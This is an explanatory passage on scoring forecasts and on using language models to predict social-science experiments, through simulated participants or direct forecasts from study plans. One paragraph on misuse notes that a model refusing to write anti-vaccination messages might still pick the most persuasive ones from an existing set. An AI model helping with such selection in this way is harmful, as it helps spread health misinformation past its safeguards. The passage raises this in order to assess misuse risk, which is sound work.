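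interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the result falls outside the range)

A lower score is better. For an 80% range, α is 0.2 and the multiplier is 10. If the range is 0 to 0.20 SD and the result is 0.10, the score is the width of the range, 0.20. If the result is 0.25, the score is 0.20 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.70.

The multiplier gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. Raising the top of the range slightly always adds that amount to the penalty for width, but it reduces the penalty for a miss by ten times as much whenever the result is above the top. This improves the expected score as long as the chance of a result above the top is more than 10%. The best top is therefore the value that the forecaster thinks the result has a 10% chance of exceeding, and the same reasoning applies to the bottom.

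Each end of the range is a forecast of a quantile, a value that the result should fall below with a given probability τ. For an 80% range, τ is 0.1 at the bottom and 0.9 at the top. Quantile loss scores one such value v at a time:

quantile loss = τ(y − v) if the result y is above v, and (1 − τ)(v − y) if it is below

With a result of 0.25, the loss is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 for the bottom of the range and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for the top. Multiplying their sum by 2/α gives the interval score of 0.70 again. For the median, τ is 0.5, so the loss is half the absolute error.

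Some forecasters give a whole probability distribution. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for whether the result falls below each possible threshold. If the forecast is a single number, this score equals the absolute error. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which gathered forecasts of US cases and deaths, approximated the score from a median and 11 ranges per forecast.

Even strictly proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently. Bracher and colleagues give an example with two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. The first has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the second has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The logarithmic score ranks the first higher because it gave 190 a slightly higher probability, while the score based on ranges ranks the second higher because it was closer. The second forecast would have been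 more useful for planning hospital beds, because it would have led to more beds.

### Multiple choice, tolerances and written answers

Many tests of models use simpler scoring. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. About 40% are multiple choice, 28% require a number, and 32% require a written prediction.

Multiple choice measures whether a model can recognize the right outcome among plausible wrong ones. With k options and one right answer, guessing scores 1/k. The skill score from before applies here too, with guessing as the baseline:

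skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A model that gets 40% right with four options has a skill of 0.20. If every multiple-choice question in SciPredict had one right answer among its three or four options, guessing on those questions alone would score 10–13% on the whole test. The models scored between 14% and 26%. But some questions may have several right options. If a model has to pick the exact set, four options allow 15 answers, and guessing gets about 7% of such questions right.

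Sehwag and colleagues also asked the same questions without answer options, and accuracy fell in nearly every model family. This suggests that the options had helped, but the marking also changed, and stricter marking may explain part of the drop.

For numbers, experts set a range of acceptable answers, which is part of the marking, unlike the forecast ranges above. The model is right if its number falls inside. This score measures whether forecasts are close enough to be useful, but it counts near misses and large errors as equally wrong. It also has no fixed chance level. If the charity accepts anything within 0.04 SD of the true effect, answering 0.08 for every letter gets two of the four right, while the doubled forecasts, which put the letters in perfect order, get only one. Noise in the measured effect also limits the score. If the charity accepts answers within 0.05 SD of the measured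 effect, which is one standard error, even someone who knows the true effect will be marked wrong about 32% of the time.

Written answers come closest to what a scientist would say. Exact word matching rarely works for them, because "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" are the same answer, so researchers often have another model mark the answers. In SciPredict, Gemini 3 Pro compared each answer with a rubric, a list of up to ten criteria written by experts. The score a guesser would get depends on the criteria. A guesser has about an even chance of meeting the criterion "Predicts that donations rise", and about one chance in eight of meeting a rubric that requires all three of three independent predictions like it. Researchers can estimate the chance score by marking answers from a model that hasn't seen the study's description.

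*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) identifies three common problems with such marking: the marking model may apply the criteria inconsistently, give marks that nobody can trace to anything in the answer, or be stricter or more lenient than human markers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests for another problem, marks that can be predicted without the answer, by training classifiers on the rubric's wording alone. The classifiers' accuracy would show how much of the marking a program could reproduce without reading any forecasts, but high accuracy wouldn't prove the marks wrong, since some criteria are easier to meet than others.

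Marking errors matter most when models are usually wrong. Suppose a model gets 20% of its predictions right, and the marker misjudges 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The measured accuracy will be 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 26%. Sehwag and colleagues repeated their marking with GPT-5.2 and found no significant difference in accuracy. This makes it less likely that their results depend on the quirks of one marker, but two models can accept the same wrong answers, so experts still need to mark a sample by hand.

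### Reading a model's confidence

A model that is right 30% of the time could still be useful if its confidence showed which predictions were correct. Researchers measure a model's confidence in two main ways.

The simpler way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. The model writes "I am 80% sure" after its answer, or picks a number from 1 to 5. This works with any model, but models tend to give the same few numbers. According to *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the confidence models state after answering is generally more informative than the confidence they state before.

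The other way uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) at each step. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. That probability is a poor guide to whether the claim is true, because a model that is sure letter B will win can still be unsure how to phrase it. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) instead has the model check its own answer and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token, adding up the probabilities of variants such as capitalized forms.

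The two ways can also be combined. One method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the probability the model gives to each of the ten possible first digits after "0." and uses these to compute a weighted average, counting an 8 as 0.85 and a 7 as 0.75. If the model gives 8 a probability of 60% and 7 a probability of 40%, its confidence is 0.81. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that a similar method spread out the bunched numbers and made them slightly more informative.

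A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can disagree, and according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), good calibration in one doesn't imply good calibration in the other. Token probabilities used to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but that is less clear for models that reason at length before answering. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons using such models, probably because their uncertainty is spread over the whole chain of reasoning. Many companies don't reveal their models' token probabilities.

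The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. For yes-or-no forecasts, the AUROC compares the probabilities given to events that happened with those given to events that didn't. The bold forecaster of the 100 letters has an AUROC of 0.70, and correcting the 80% to 40% leaves it unchanged because the order stays the same.

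AUROC and calibration have to be checked separately. A model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied a small model trained to forecast news events. The model's stated confidence had a respectable AUROC of 0.758, but when it stated 93% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time. A small classifier trained to estimate confidence from the model's internal activity had almost the same AUROC and about half the calibration error.

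A high AUROC can also come from mixing easy and hard questions. If a model is both more confident and more accurate on multiple-choice questions than on numerical ones, its confidence will seem informative even if it is unrelated to accuracy within either format. Computing the AUROC separately for each format avoids this. In SciPredict, the human experts' confidence was related to their accuracy, but the models' confidence hardly was, even with the formats pooled.

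## Predicting an experiment by simulating its participants

When a model plays recipients such as Ms. Olson, researchers often call the method "silicon sampling", because the model's answers replace those of a sample of people.

### From one persona to a predicted effect

Each prompt contains a persona, a text stimulus and the questions that participants would answer (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*). For the charity, the persona might be a 67-year-old retired teacher who gave $25 two years ago. The stimulus is the full text of letter B, and the question is how much she sends back. Researchers can invent personas to match a population or base them on real people. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the model survey answers about each person's background, attitudes and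 personality, along with a short written portrait.

The charity repeats this for many personas, in the same proportions as on its mailing list. The mix matters if a letter works better on some people than on others. Suppose letter B adds $4 among past donors and nothing among everyone else. If half of the list has given before, the average effect is $2, but using personas of whom only a quarter are past donors would give a forecast of $1. The charity can also vary the wording of the instructions and average over the versions, so that the forecast doesn't depend on one phrasing. The predicted effect is the difference between the average simulated gifts after letter B and after the usual letter.

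An advantage of simulation over a real trial is that the charity can give the same persona both letters in separate prompts, whereas a real recipient can read only one of them without having seen the other. Most of the differences between personas then cancel when the charity compares the letters. If simulated gifts have a standard deviation of $20, and a persona's answers to the two letters have a correlation of 0.8, then the difference in average gift has a standard error of about 45 cents with 800 personas. With two separate groups of 800, the standard error would be $1.

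Adding personas reduces the standard error and costs very little, but it only brings the charity's estimate closer to the model's average answer, which may not be what people would do. Zhu and colleagues separate two possible causes of a mismatch. The personas may differ from the real population, for instance because nobody told the model which recipients are in debt. Or the personas may be accurate, but the model may respond to the letter differently from the people it is imitating. Choosing personas more carefully would not correct unrealistic responses.

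### Seventy survey experiments

The main test of the method is a study by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026. They gathered 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects in total. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in 2023) answer the survey questions as a representative mix of Americans would after seeing each version of the material, then compared the average answers.

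GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the 2024 working paper that preceded the *Nature* article, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects. The correlation in the *Nature* study also stayed high for experiments that were not yet public at GPT-4's training cut-off.

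Prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also did well. A downloaded copy doesn't change, so other researchers can use it to check the work. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote about the study, notes that companies can change or retire their own models without notice, after which nobody can repeat the predictions made with them.

GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people, which is a demanding comparison because the average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than nearly all of the individual ones. According to Bickley, combining the model's predictions with the human ones was more accurate than using either alone, which makes sense if people and models make partly different mistakes. For example, if both have the same mean squared error and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the two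 forecasts reduces the mean squared error by a quarter.

GPT-4's predictions were generally accurate for all the demographic groups the researchers compared, but some of the differences in accuracy favored white and Republican samples. Forecasts for a charity whose donors are mostly neither white nor Republican are likely to be somewhat less accurate than the overall correlation suggests.

The correlations were lower in a second collection, which contained 15 megastudies (large experiments that each test many interventions against the same outcome) and 606 effects. They were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts, so the drop may be due more to the task than to the model. The interventions in a megastudy are often similar, and noise in the results lowers the correlation more when the true effects differ little.

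Ashokkumar and colleagues used their collections to try out several applications. Simulations could supplement a small pilot study, help researchers choose which interventions to test, or identify published effects worth replicating. The team also surveyed 460 social scientists about how they would probably use such predictions and what risks they saw.

The researchers tested the risk of misuse, among others, by checking whether GPT-4 could identify social media content that would make people less willing to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write anti-vaccination messages and still help someone pick the most effective ones from an existing set. A safeguard that only blocks requests to write harmful text would not prevent this.

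### Direction, interactions and false alarms

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, used simulated participants to rerun psychology experiments from leading journals. Their 2025 revision covers 156 experiments and uses GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects and 46–63% of the interactions. They did significantly worse in studies on sensitive topics such as race, gender and ethics.

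An interaction is a difference between two effects. If letter B adds $3 among past donors and $1 among new ones, and the two groups are equally large, the main effect is $2 and the interaction is also $2. The interaction is much harder to measure. With 800 people per letter, the standard error is $1 for the main effect and $2 for the interaction. Some of the interactions that the models failed to reproduce may therefore have been due to chance in the original experiments.

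More worryingly, the simulations found a significant effect in 68–83% of the cases where the original experiment had found none. They reproduced real main effects at nearly the same rate, so a significant simulated result is very weak evidence that people will respond at all. Some of the original experiments may have missed a real effect because their samples were small, but this is unlikely to explain most of the null findings.

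The direction of a simulated effect is more informative. Models that only guessed the direction would have reproduced at most about half of the main effects. Zhu and colleagues also found good agreement on direction when they simulated three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In one experiment, participants choose a response to an epidemic, which the researchers describe as either lives saved or lives lost. In another, they judge whether a harmful military incident was deliberate, and in the third, they rate a proposal from their own side or from an adversary. For participants who decided alone, the simulations led to the same conclusion as the human data in all three experiments.

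They also simulated groups. In some, members of equal status discussed the problem, and the group's decision was the median of their final answers. In others, advisers spoke to a leader, who then decided. The simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons. This is weak evidence by itself, since guessing each direction at random would get at least five right about 11% of the time. The biases are also well known, and GPT-4o's training data almost certainly included many descriptions of the epidemic problem.

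### Why the effects come out too large

Simulations usually exaggerate effects. In the 70 survey experiments, GPT-4's predictions were about twice as large as the measured effects. Cui and colleagues found that simulated effects, measured in Fisher's z (a rescaled correlation), were two to three times as large as those in the human studies. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that some models reproduced the direction of the effects and the interactions in a human experiment, while others exaggerated or distorted the effect sizes.

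One possible reason is that simulated people are too much alike. Suppose letter B raises the average gift by $2 among both real and simulated recipients, but the standard deviation of gifts is $20 among the real ones and only $8 among the simulated ones. The real effect is 0.10 SD and the simulated effect is 0.25 SD, even though the model predicted the dollar difference exactly. Cui and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that their simulations had narrower confidence intervals than the human studies. Too little variation would also help explain the false alarms, because it makes a small difference easier to detect. The charity can avoid this problem by keeping the forecast in dollars, or by dividing it by the standard deviation of last year's real donations.

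Simulated survey respondents show the same lack of variety. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) of the Pew Research Center found that they made some opinions look nearly universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. A model that turns each persona into a stereotype would make both mistakes.

Too little variety can also distort the raw difference between two conditions. Suppose 45% of people would donate after the usual letter and 55% after letter B. If the model always gives the more likely answer, it predicts that nobody donates after the usual letter and everyone donates after letter B, so a 10-point effect becomes a 100-point effect. At the more realistic rates of 10% and 13%, the same model would predict no donations after either letter, and the effect would disappear. Varied personas reduce these distortions, because some need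 less persuasion than others to change their answer.

Researchers can avoid the jumps by using the probabilities the model assigns to all the possible answers instead of only its top choice. But these probabilities may be too extreme. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, tends to narrow the range of a model's answers. Its own tests therefore use base models, which have not been post-trained.

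Missing information about the participants could also make the predictions less accurate, but adding more doesn't necessarily help. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested whether Republicans would respond better to news articles that an LLM had edited to remove bias. The researchers then repeated the study with 176 participants simulated by OpenAI's o3-mini. Each was based on one human participant's age, gender, race, trust in the media, cognitive flexibility, attachment to the party and familiarity with each headline. The model still overestimated how well the editing would work.

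Simulations may also overestimate effects because a model processes every word of a letter, while many real recipients skim it or throw it away unopened. If letter B adds $4 among people who read it, but only half the recipients do, its average effect is $2. A simulation in which everyone reads the letter would predict $4. Researchers could check this explanation by comparing the simulated effects with those among participants known to have read the material.

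*The AI interviewer* notes that some researchers also warn of confounding. In a real trial, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the letter. In a simulation, the model fills in whatever the persona leaves out, and it may do so differently for different letters. For example, a promise to double every gift might suggest that the charity wrote to its most loyal supporters. The simulated gifts would then rise partly because the model had imagined more generous people.

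Finally, models can react to a change in wording differently from people. Schröder and colleagues slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research, and the models' ratings became significantly less similar to human ratings, though the size of the drop varied between models. This is a serious problem for predicting treatment effects, because the treatment and control texts in a survey experiment often differ by only a few words. A model could closely match people's answers to a familiar text and still wrongly predict how those answers change when the text is reworded.

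Some of the exaggeration may come from something other than simulation, since people who forecast trials directly also expect effects about twice as large as the actual ones. Both people and models learn from published research, where treatments that worked tend to get more attention.

### What rescaling fixes

The obvious correction is to halve the predictions. If results are on average half of what the model forecast, whatever the size of the forecast, they lie on average halfway between the forecast and zero. The uncorrected forecasts then have the same mean squared error as a forecast of no effect, so their skill against it is 0, however high their correlation with the results. The same was true of the doubled forecasts for the charity's four letters. After halving, the skill of the model's forecasts against the average-effect baseline equals the squared correlation, or about 0.72 if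 the correlation is 0.85.

Halving every forecast leaves their order unchanged, so it can't help the charity choose between letters. It also can't correct a forecast in the wrong direction, and a letter with no effect that was forecast at 0.10 SD would still be forecast at 0.05 SD. It doesn't make the simulated people more varied either.

A single multiplier also works only if the model exaggerates all effects equally. If the model predicts three times the true effect of emotional stories but the correct effect of matching offers, halving its forecasts would leave those for stories 50% too high and those for matching offers 50% too low. The charity could use a separate multiplier for each kind of letter, but it would need past trials of each kind to calculate them.

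More elaborate corrections have the same limitation. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* looked at thousands of A/B tests (randomized experiments that compare versions of something, such as a web page or headline) by the news site Upworthy. Only certain methods of calibrating the model's outputs against human data recovered the treatment effect, and those methods depend on conditions that nobody can verify for a new treatment. The conditions become less plausible the more the treatment differs from past ones, so the correction is least trustworthy for the unusual ideas that the charity knows least about. A safer option is to use simulated answers alongside data from real participants, which is the main proposal in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*.

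### Training a model on participants' answers

Researchers can also try to make the simulated participants more realistic, instead of correcting the forecasts afterwards. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* by fine-tuning models, or training them further on examples of a particular task. They assembled a dataset, SocSci210, of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 American survey experiments. Each example combines a participant's demographic details, the material that person saw and a question, and the model learns to predict the person's answer.

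They trained models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. They rescaled every question to run from 0 to 1, then scored how closely the simulated answers to each question, in each experimental condition, matched the distribution of real answers. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the simulated answers would have to move, on average, to produce the real distribution.

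| Source of the answers | Average distance from the real answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B before fine-tuning | 0.205 |
| All answers equally common | 0.203 |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after fine-tuning | 0.151 |
| Random resamples of the real answers | 0.125 |

Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model did no better than assuming that every answer was equally common. Fine-tuning cut its distance by 26%, to 13% below GPT-4o's. The resamples show roughly how much of the distance comes from chance in who took part. The fine-tuned model closed about two-thirds of the gap between the equal-answers guess and the resamples, and GPT-4o closed a little over a third.

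However, fine-tuning made the model less accurate at predicting individual answers. Its score, which is 100% minus the average error as a share of the scale, fell from 72.9% to 69.5% because its answers were more varied. If people's answers are spread evenly from 1 to 7, always predicting 4 scores about 71%, while predicting each number equally often scores only about 62%, even though it matches the spread of people's answers. Rewarding a model for its best guess about each person can therefore produce simulated people who are too similar. Another training method, which taught the model to prefer a person's real answer to one from somebody with a different background, scored better on individual answers but worse on the overall spread.

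The improvement was much larger when the model had been fine-tuned on other conditions of the same experiment. The distance for a Llama model then fell by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063, below the 0.090 for resampled human answers. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that models may correctly predict how a treatment shifts people's answers, and that their errors are mainly in the baseline answers.

But their score can't show this, because a model could score very well by predicting that the treatment has no effect. Suppose a treatment shifts everyone's answer by 0.10 standard deviations, and the standard deviation is 0.3 on the rescaled question. The shift is then only 0.03. A model that copied the control group's answers would be about 0.03 away from the treated group's, apart from noise, even though it predicted no effect.

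*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) tested whether statistical realism, meaning that simulated answers look like real ones, goes along with accurate estimates of treatment effects. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 interventions on climate change. Realistic answers were a weak guide to accurate estimates, and choosing prompts to make the answers more realistic could make the estimates less accurate. In simulations of vaccination trials, *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) similarly found that trained models could reproduce the outcomes without learning how the interventions changed them.

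### Whether larger models simulate people better

Most of these tests used models well behind the best ones of 2026. Zhu and colleagues did check several frontier models, but only on the direction of effects and without the personas. It is therefore unclear whether the newest models still exaggerate effects twofold.

Ziems and colleagues studied how simulation improves with scale. They first tested 85 models that shared the same architecture and source of training text but were trained with different amounts of computation. The tests covered opinion surveys, choices in psychology experiments, and changes in people's lives over time. In all three, prediction error fell steadily as computation increased. For the psychology experiments, a simple trend line accounted for 97% of the variation in error between models.

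They then used 35 larger open-weight models to estimate how lower error would affect accuracy. Accuracy on most opinion and behavior tasks should improve quickly with scale, especially for populations that are well represented in English text on the web. It should improve more slowly for predicting changes in people's lives and for predicting the opinions of underrepresented groups.

Larger models were no better at reproducing some human tendencies. One was risk aversion, such as preferring a sure $50 to an even chance of $110 or nothing. Another was how people apply what they learned about rewards in one task to a related one. Even after fine-tuning, models with 8 billion parameters did no better on these tasks than models with half a billion. A larger model therefore might not give the charity a better forecast of whether donors would prefer a small guaranteed gift to a raffle ticket.

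## Forecasting effects directly from a study plan

The charity can give the model the trial's plan and ask directly for letter B's effect, with an 80% range, instead of simulating hundreds of donors. The model can start from the usual effect of matching offers, lower it because many recipients won't open the envelope, and widen the range because results from 800 people per group are noisy. It can also forecast outcomes that are hard to act out, such as a restaurant's food waste or a pupil's mathematics score at the end of a school year. But the method relies on what the model has learned about past trials, which may be little help with an idea unlike anything researchers have tried.

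### An early test on a single experiment

*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) used an experiment on how people judge colleagues who get angry at work. Independent teams had designed 27 versions of it, and 7,665 people in 23 countries had taken part. Each participant saw a man or a woman react to a workplace incident, either angrily or not, and rated that person's competence, warmth, dominance, assertiveness, status and lack of control. The effect of anger on each rating was calculated separately for male and female targets and for male and female raters, giving 24 effects.

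The researchers asked for forecasts of all 24 effects in one prompt, which they ran 50 times on each of two OpenAI models. Because they already knew the results and could have steered the models through the wording, they committed to a single prompt. They compared the models' average forecasts with those of 119 researchers and of two groups of volunteers, mostly students.

| Forecaster | Correlation of the average forecast with the results | Mean squared error of the average forecast |
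|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 119 researchers | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| Volunteers, first group | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Volunteers, second group | 0.84 | 0.17 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had the same training cut-off, so newer text can't explain the jump in performance between them. But the correlations are less impressive than they sound, because the gender of the target and of the rater mattered little, so the 24 effects were close to six effects measured four times each. Lippert and colleagues note that the high correlations come largely from differences between the six ratings. To achieve one, a forecaster mainly needed to know that an outburst changes how warm people seem differently from how dominant they seem, and a crowd of students knew that too. GPT-4 was much better than the students at predicting how large the effects would be.

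In a second experiment, after forecasting unaided for 25 minutes, the volunteers had another 25 minutes to revise their answers, one group with a GPT-4 chatbot and the other with web search. The median volunteer's mean squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23 with the chatbot and from 0.30 to 0.28 with web search. Only the improvement with the chatbot was statistically significant, but the two improvements didn't differ significantly from each other, so the chatbot may have helped no more than web search. A single run of GPT-4 had a median error of 0.09, so most volunteers with the chatbot would have done better to ask it for all 24 forecasts and submit them unchanged.

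### Picking the true conclusion

Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, covered far more trials but set an easier task. They collected 276 field experiments, which take place in everyday settings instead of a laboratory, from leading economics journals. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus summarized each experiment's design, listed its conclusions (1,261 in total), and wrote two false versions of each conclusion. If a paper found that housing vouchers reduce employment, the false versions were that vouchers increase employment and that the two are unrelated. The researchers asked OpenAI's models 20 times per conclusion to pick the true version from the three. GPT-4o was right 75% of the time when it answered immediately, and 78% when the prompt had it first consider the factors that would determine the result.

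Random guessing would get a third right. A constant guess such as "the effect is positive" would probably do much better, but Chen and colleagues report no such baseline. A similar test, *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025), gives an idea of how well it might do. It asked 19 models whether findings from top economics and finance journals were positive, negative, null or mixed. The smallest model got 57% of the economics questions right, and its average score across the four categories is close to the score for answering "positive" every time. If a constant guess also scored 57% on the field experiments, GPT-4o's skill measured against that guess would be about 0.49, compared with 0.67 when measured against random guessing. But the two collections differ, and many of the findings in EconCausal don't come from experiments.

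EconCausal also found that, on average, the models were right about 78% of positive effects and 64% of negative ones, but only 19% of null results. This weakness matters to anyone funding trials. The three-way choice is badly suited to testing predictions of null results, because a null result has no natural opposite to use as a false version.

When the models in the field-experiment test were wrong, they were usually wrong every time. They got 71% of the conclusions right in nearly all attempts and 18% right in almost none, so asking again and taking the most common answer wouldn't help. Chen and colleagues link the failures to ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. But in their regression, topic and tone explain less than 8% of the variation in accuracy for any model. For GPT-4o with the longer prompt, the figure is 1.7%, which could easily be chance.

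The 78% may also be somewhat inflated, because Claude wrote the summaries from finished papers. The researchers checked that the summaries contained no conclusions, but a finished paper concentrates on the outcomes that turned out to be worth reporting, while a plan lists every outcome the study is meant to measure.

### From 14,103 questions to 1,459

Vivalt's 2026 study of economics trials uses language models to predict the size of each effect from the documents that researchers filed. It covers trials whose results came out in 2026. Most come from the American Economic Association's registry of randomized trials, and about half of those have a public pre-analysis plan in addition to the shorter registration.

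Vivalt began with 14,103 questions, drafted from the registrations and plans alone so that the results couldn't influence the choice of questions. Only 5,307 of them, or 38%, had a matching result in the finished paper. A plan can list more combinations of outcome, subgroup and date than a paper has room to report. Vivalt also removed results that couldn't be converted to standard deviations or didn't correspond closely enough to the question, and dropped every paper with any result that might have been public before the models' cut-off dates. This left 1,459 questions from 36 papers, about a tenth of the original questions.

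The remaining trials include tests of reminders to take HIV medication, AI tutoring, school phone bans and free newspaper subscriptions in Brazil. A few are audits rather than tests of a program. One measures how differently nursing homes respond to applicants of different races.

Each model received the study's documents and a question that specified the groups to compare, the outcome and the unit of the answer, such as percentage points or hours of work. The model gave a mean forecast and several quantiles in that unit, and Vivalt later converted the forecasts and results to standard deviations. The model therefore didn't have to guess how much people vary, which can distort simulated effects.

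The forecasts were fairly stable when Vivalt repeated the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.97 between the new forecasts and the old ones. Telling the models to work from comparable past studies, or to consider several scenarios, didn't consistently improve accuracy.

### Accuracy by model and period

Vivalt tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The models' cut-off dates differ, so Vivalt used three overlapping sets of papers, released since January, since February and since May 2026. The table shows mean squared errors, with every paper weighted equally, and the corresponding skill scores for the newest papers.

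| Forecaster | Since January (36 papers) | Since February (32 papers) | Since May (21 papers) | Skill since May, against zero | Skill since May, against the other papers' mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0398 | 0.0397 | 0.0299 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0323 | 0.0328 | 0.0233 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.0327 | 0.0332 | 0.0226 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Opus 4.8 | – | 0.0323 | 0.0226 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
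| Fable 5 | – | 0.0323 | 0.0235 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 0.0213 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Always zero | 0.086 | 0.054 | 0.0400 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Other papers' mean | 0.074 | 0.047 | 0.0348 | 0.13 | 0 |

On the newest papers, Astra's error is 29% lower than GPT-5.1's. The four models in between are too close to rank, because their errors differ by about 4%, and repeating the requests changed Fable 5's error on the papers since February by 8%.

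Noise in the trial results lowers the models' measured skill. On the questions with a usable standard error, Astra's skill against zero is 0.50. Subtracting the noise from both Astra's error and the error of predicting zero raises it to about 0.62.

Comparing the columns shows how much a few papers can matter. GPT-5.5's skill against zero is 0.62 on the papers since January but only 0.39 on those since February, a difference of just four papers. The totals imply that the average squared effect in those four was about 0.34, or effects of nearly 0.6 SD. One is an Indian trial of supervised Khan Academy lessons with "massive learning gains" in its title. GPT-5.5's mean squared error on the four papers was only about 0.03, so it evidently predicted large effects where they occurred. GPT-5.1 did nearly as well, although its cut-off was more than a year before the papers appeared. That is impressive,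 but a forecaster's skill score shouldn't depend so heavily on four papers, so the later periods are a safer guide.

Large errors are also concentrated in particular papers. Astra's error on the newest papers ranges from 0.018 to 0.022 depending on which single paper is left out. The paper whose removal lowers the error to 0.018 must have contributed about a fifth of the total error, four times its share of the papers.

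The skill scores also limit how much the models can have exaggerated. If every result were b times its forecast, the skill against zero would be:

skill = 1 − [(1 − b) / b]²

This is 0 when b is 0.5, meaning that the forecasts are twice as large as the real effects, as GPT-4's simulated effects were in the survey experiments. It reaches Astra's 0.47 when b is 0.58. Real forecasts also have other errors, so Astra's could not reach 0.47 if they were more exaggerated than this, and the slope of a line through zero that predicts results from them must be at least 0.58. Halving Astra's forecasts, as is usually advised for human forecasts, would therefore shrink them too much.

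### Ranges and longer plans

For five of the six models, the 80% ranges contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of results, close enough to 80% that the differences could be chance. GPT-5.1's ranges were too narrow and contained only 65.3%. Forecasts with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so the width of a range gave some indication of how hard a result was to predict. Vivalt suggests running trials where the forecasts are most uncertain, particularly if the results could change a policy.

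The ranges can also change which program looks best. If a funder can afford to test only a tenth of the programs and hopes for a big success, ranking them by the top of the range instead of the mean would replace 21% to 40% of its choices, depending on the model. Vivalt asked for ranges for the reported effect, and the top of such a range may be high only because the trial is small and its result noisy. Before ranking, the funder should therefore ask for a range for the true effect.

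After accounting for where studies were registered, Vivalt found that forecast errors tended to be smaller for studies with longer documents, although the pattern varied between models and registries. Vivalt hopes that fuller descriptions will improve forecasts. They may, but the studies also differ in other ways. For example, teams that write 40-page plans may run larger trials, whose results contain less noise, and the errors would then be smaller even if the extra pages didn't help the model. Someone could test this by comparing a model's forecasts from the full and shortened plans of the same trial.

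Longer plans can also include findings from a pilot study. Two papers whose plans report pilot results, on Brazilian newspapers and American nursing homes, supply 594 of the 862 questions since May. The nursing home plan lists racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points in responses, so a forecaster could do well on that paper by repeating the pilot results. But excluding all three papers since May whose plans include pilot findings leaves Astra's skill against zero about the same, at 0.48, partly because equal weighting had already limited their influence.

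Earlier findings can make a model's predictions worse. In EconCausal, models were sometimes given the direction of a related study's result before predicting a new one. Where the two results differed, the models' accuracy was 11.5 percentage points lower than without that information. A plan that cites a promising pilot could mislead a model in the same way if the full trial turns out differently.

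### Whether the forecasts can guide policy

Vivalt concludes that there is considerable scope for such forecasts to inform policy and research. The comparisons with zero and with the other papers' mean give this limited support, because both are weak baselines and the questions are not a random sample of what a government might ask.

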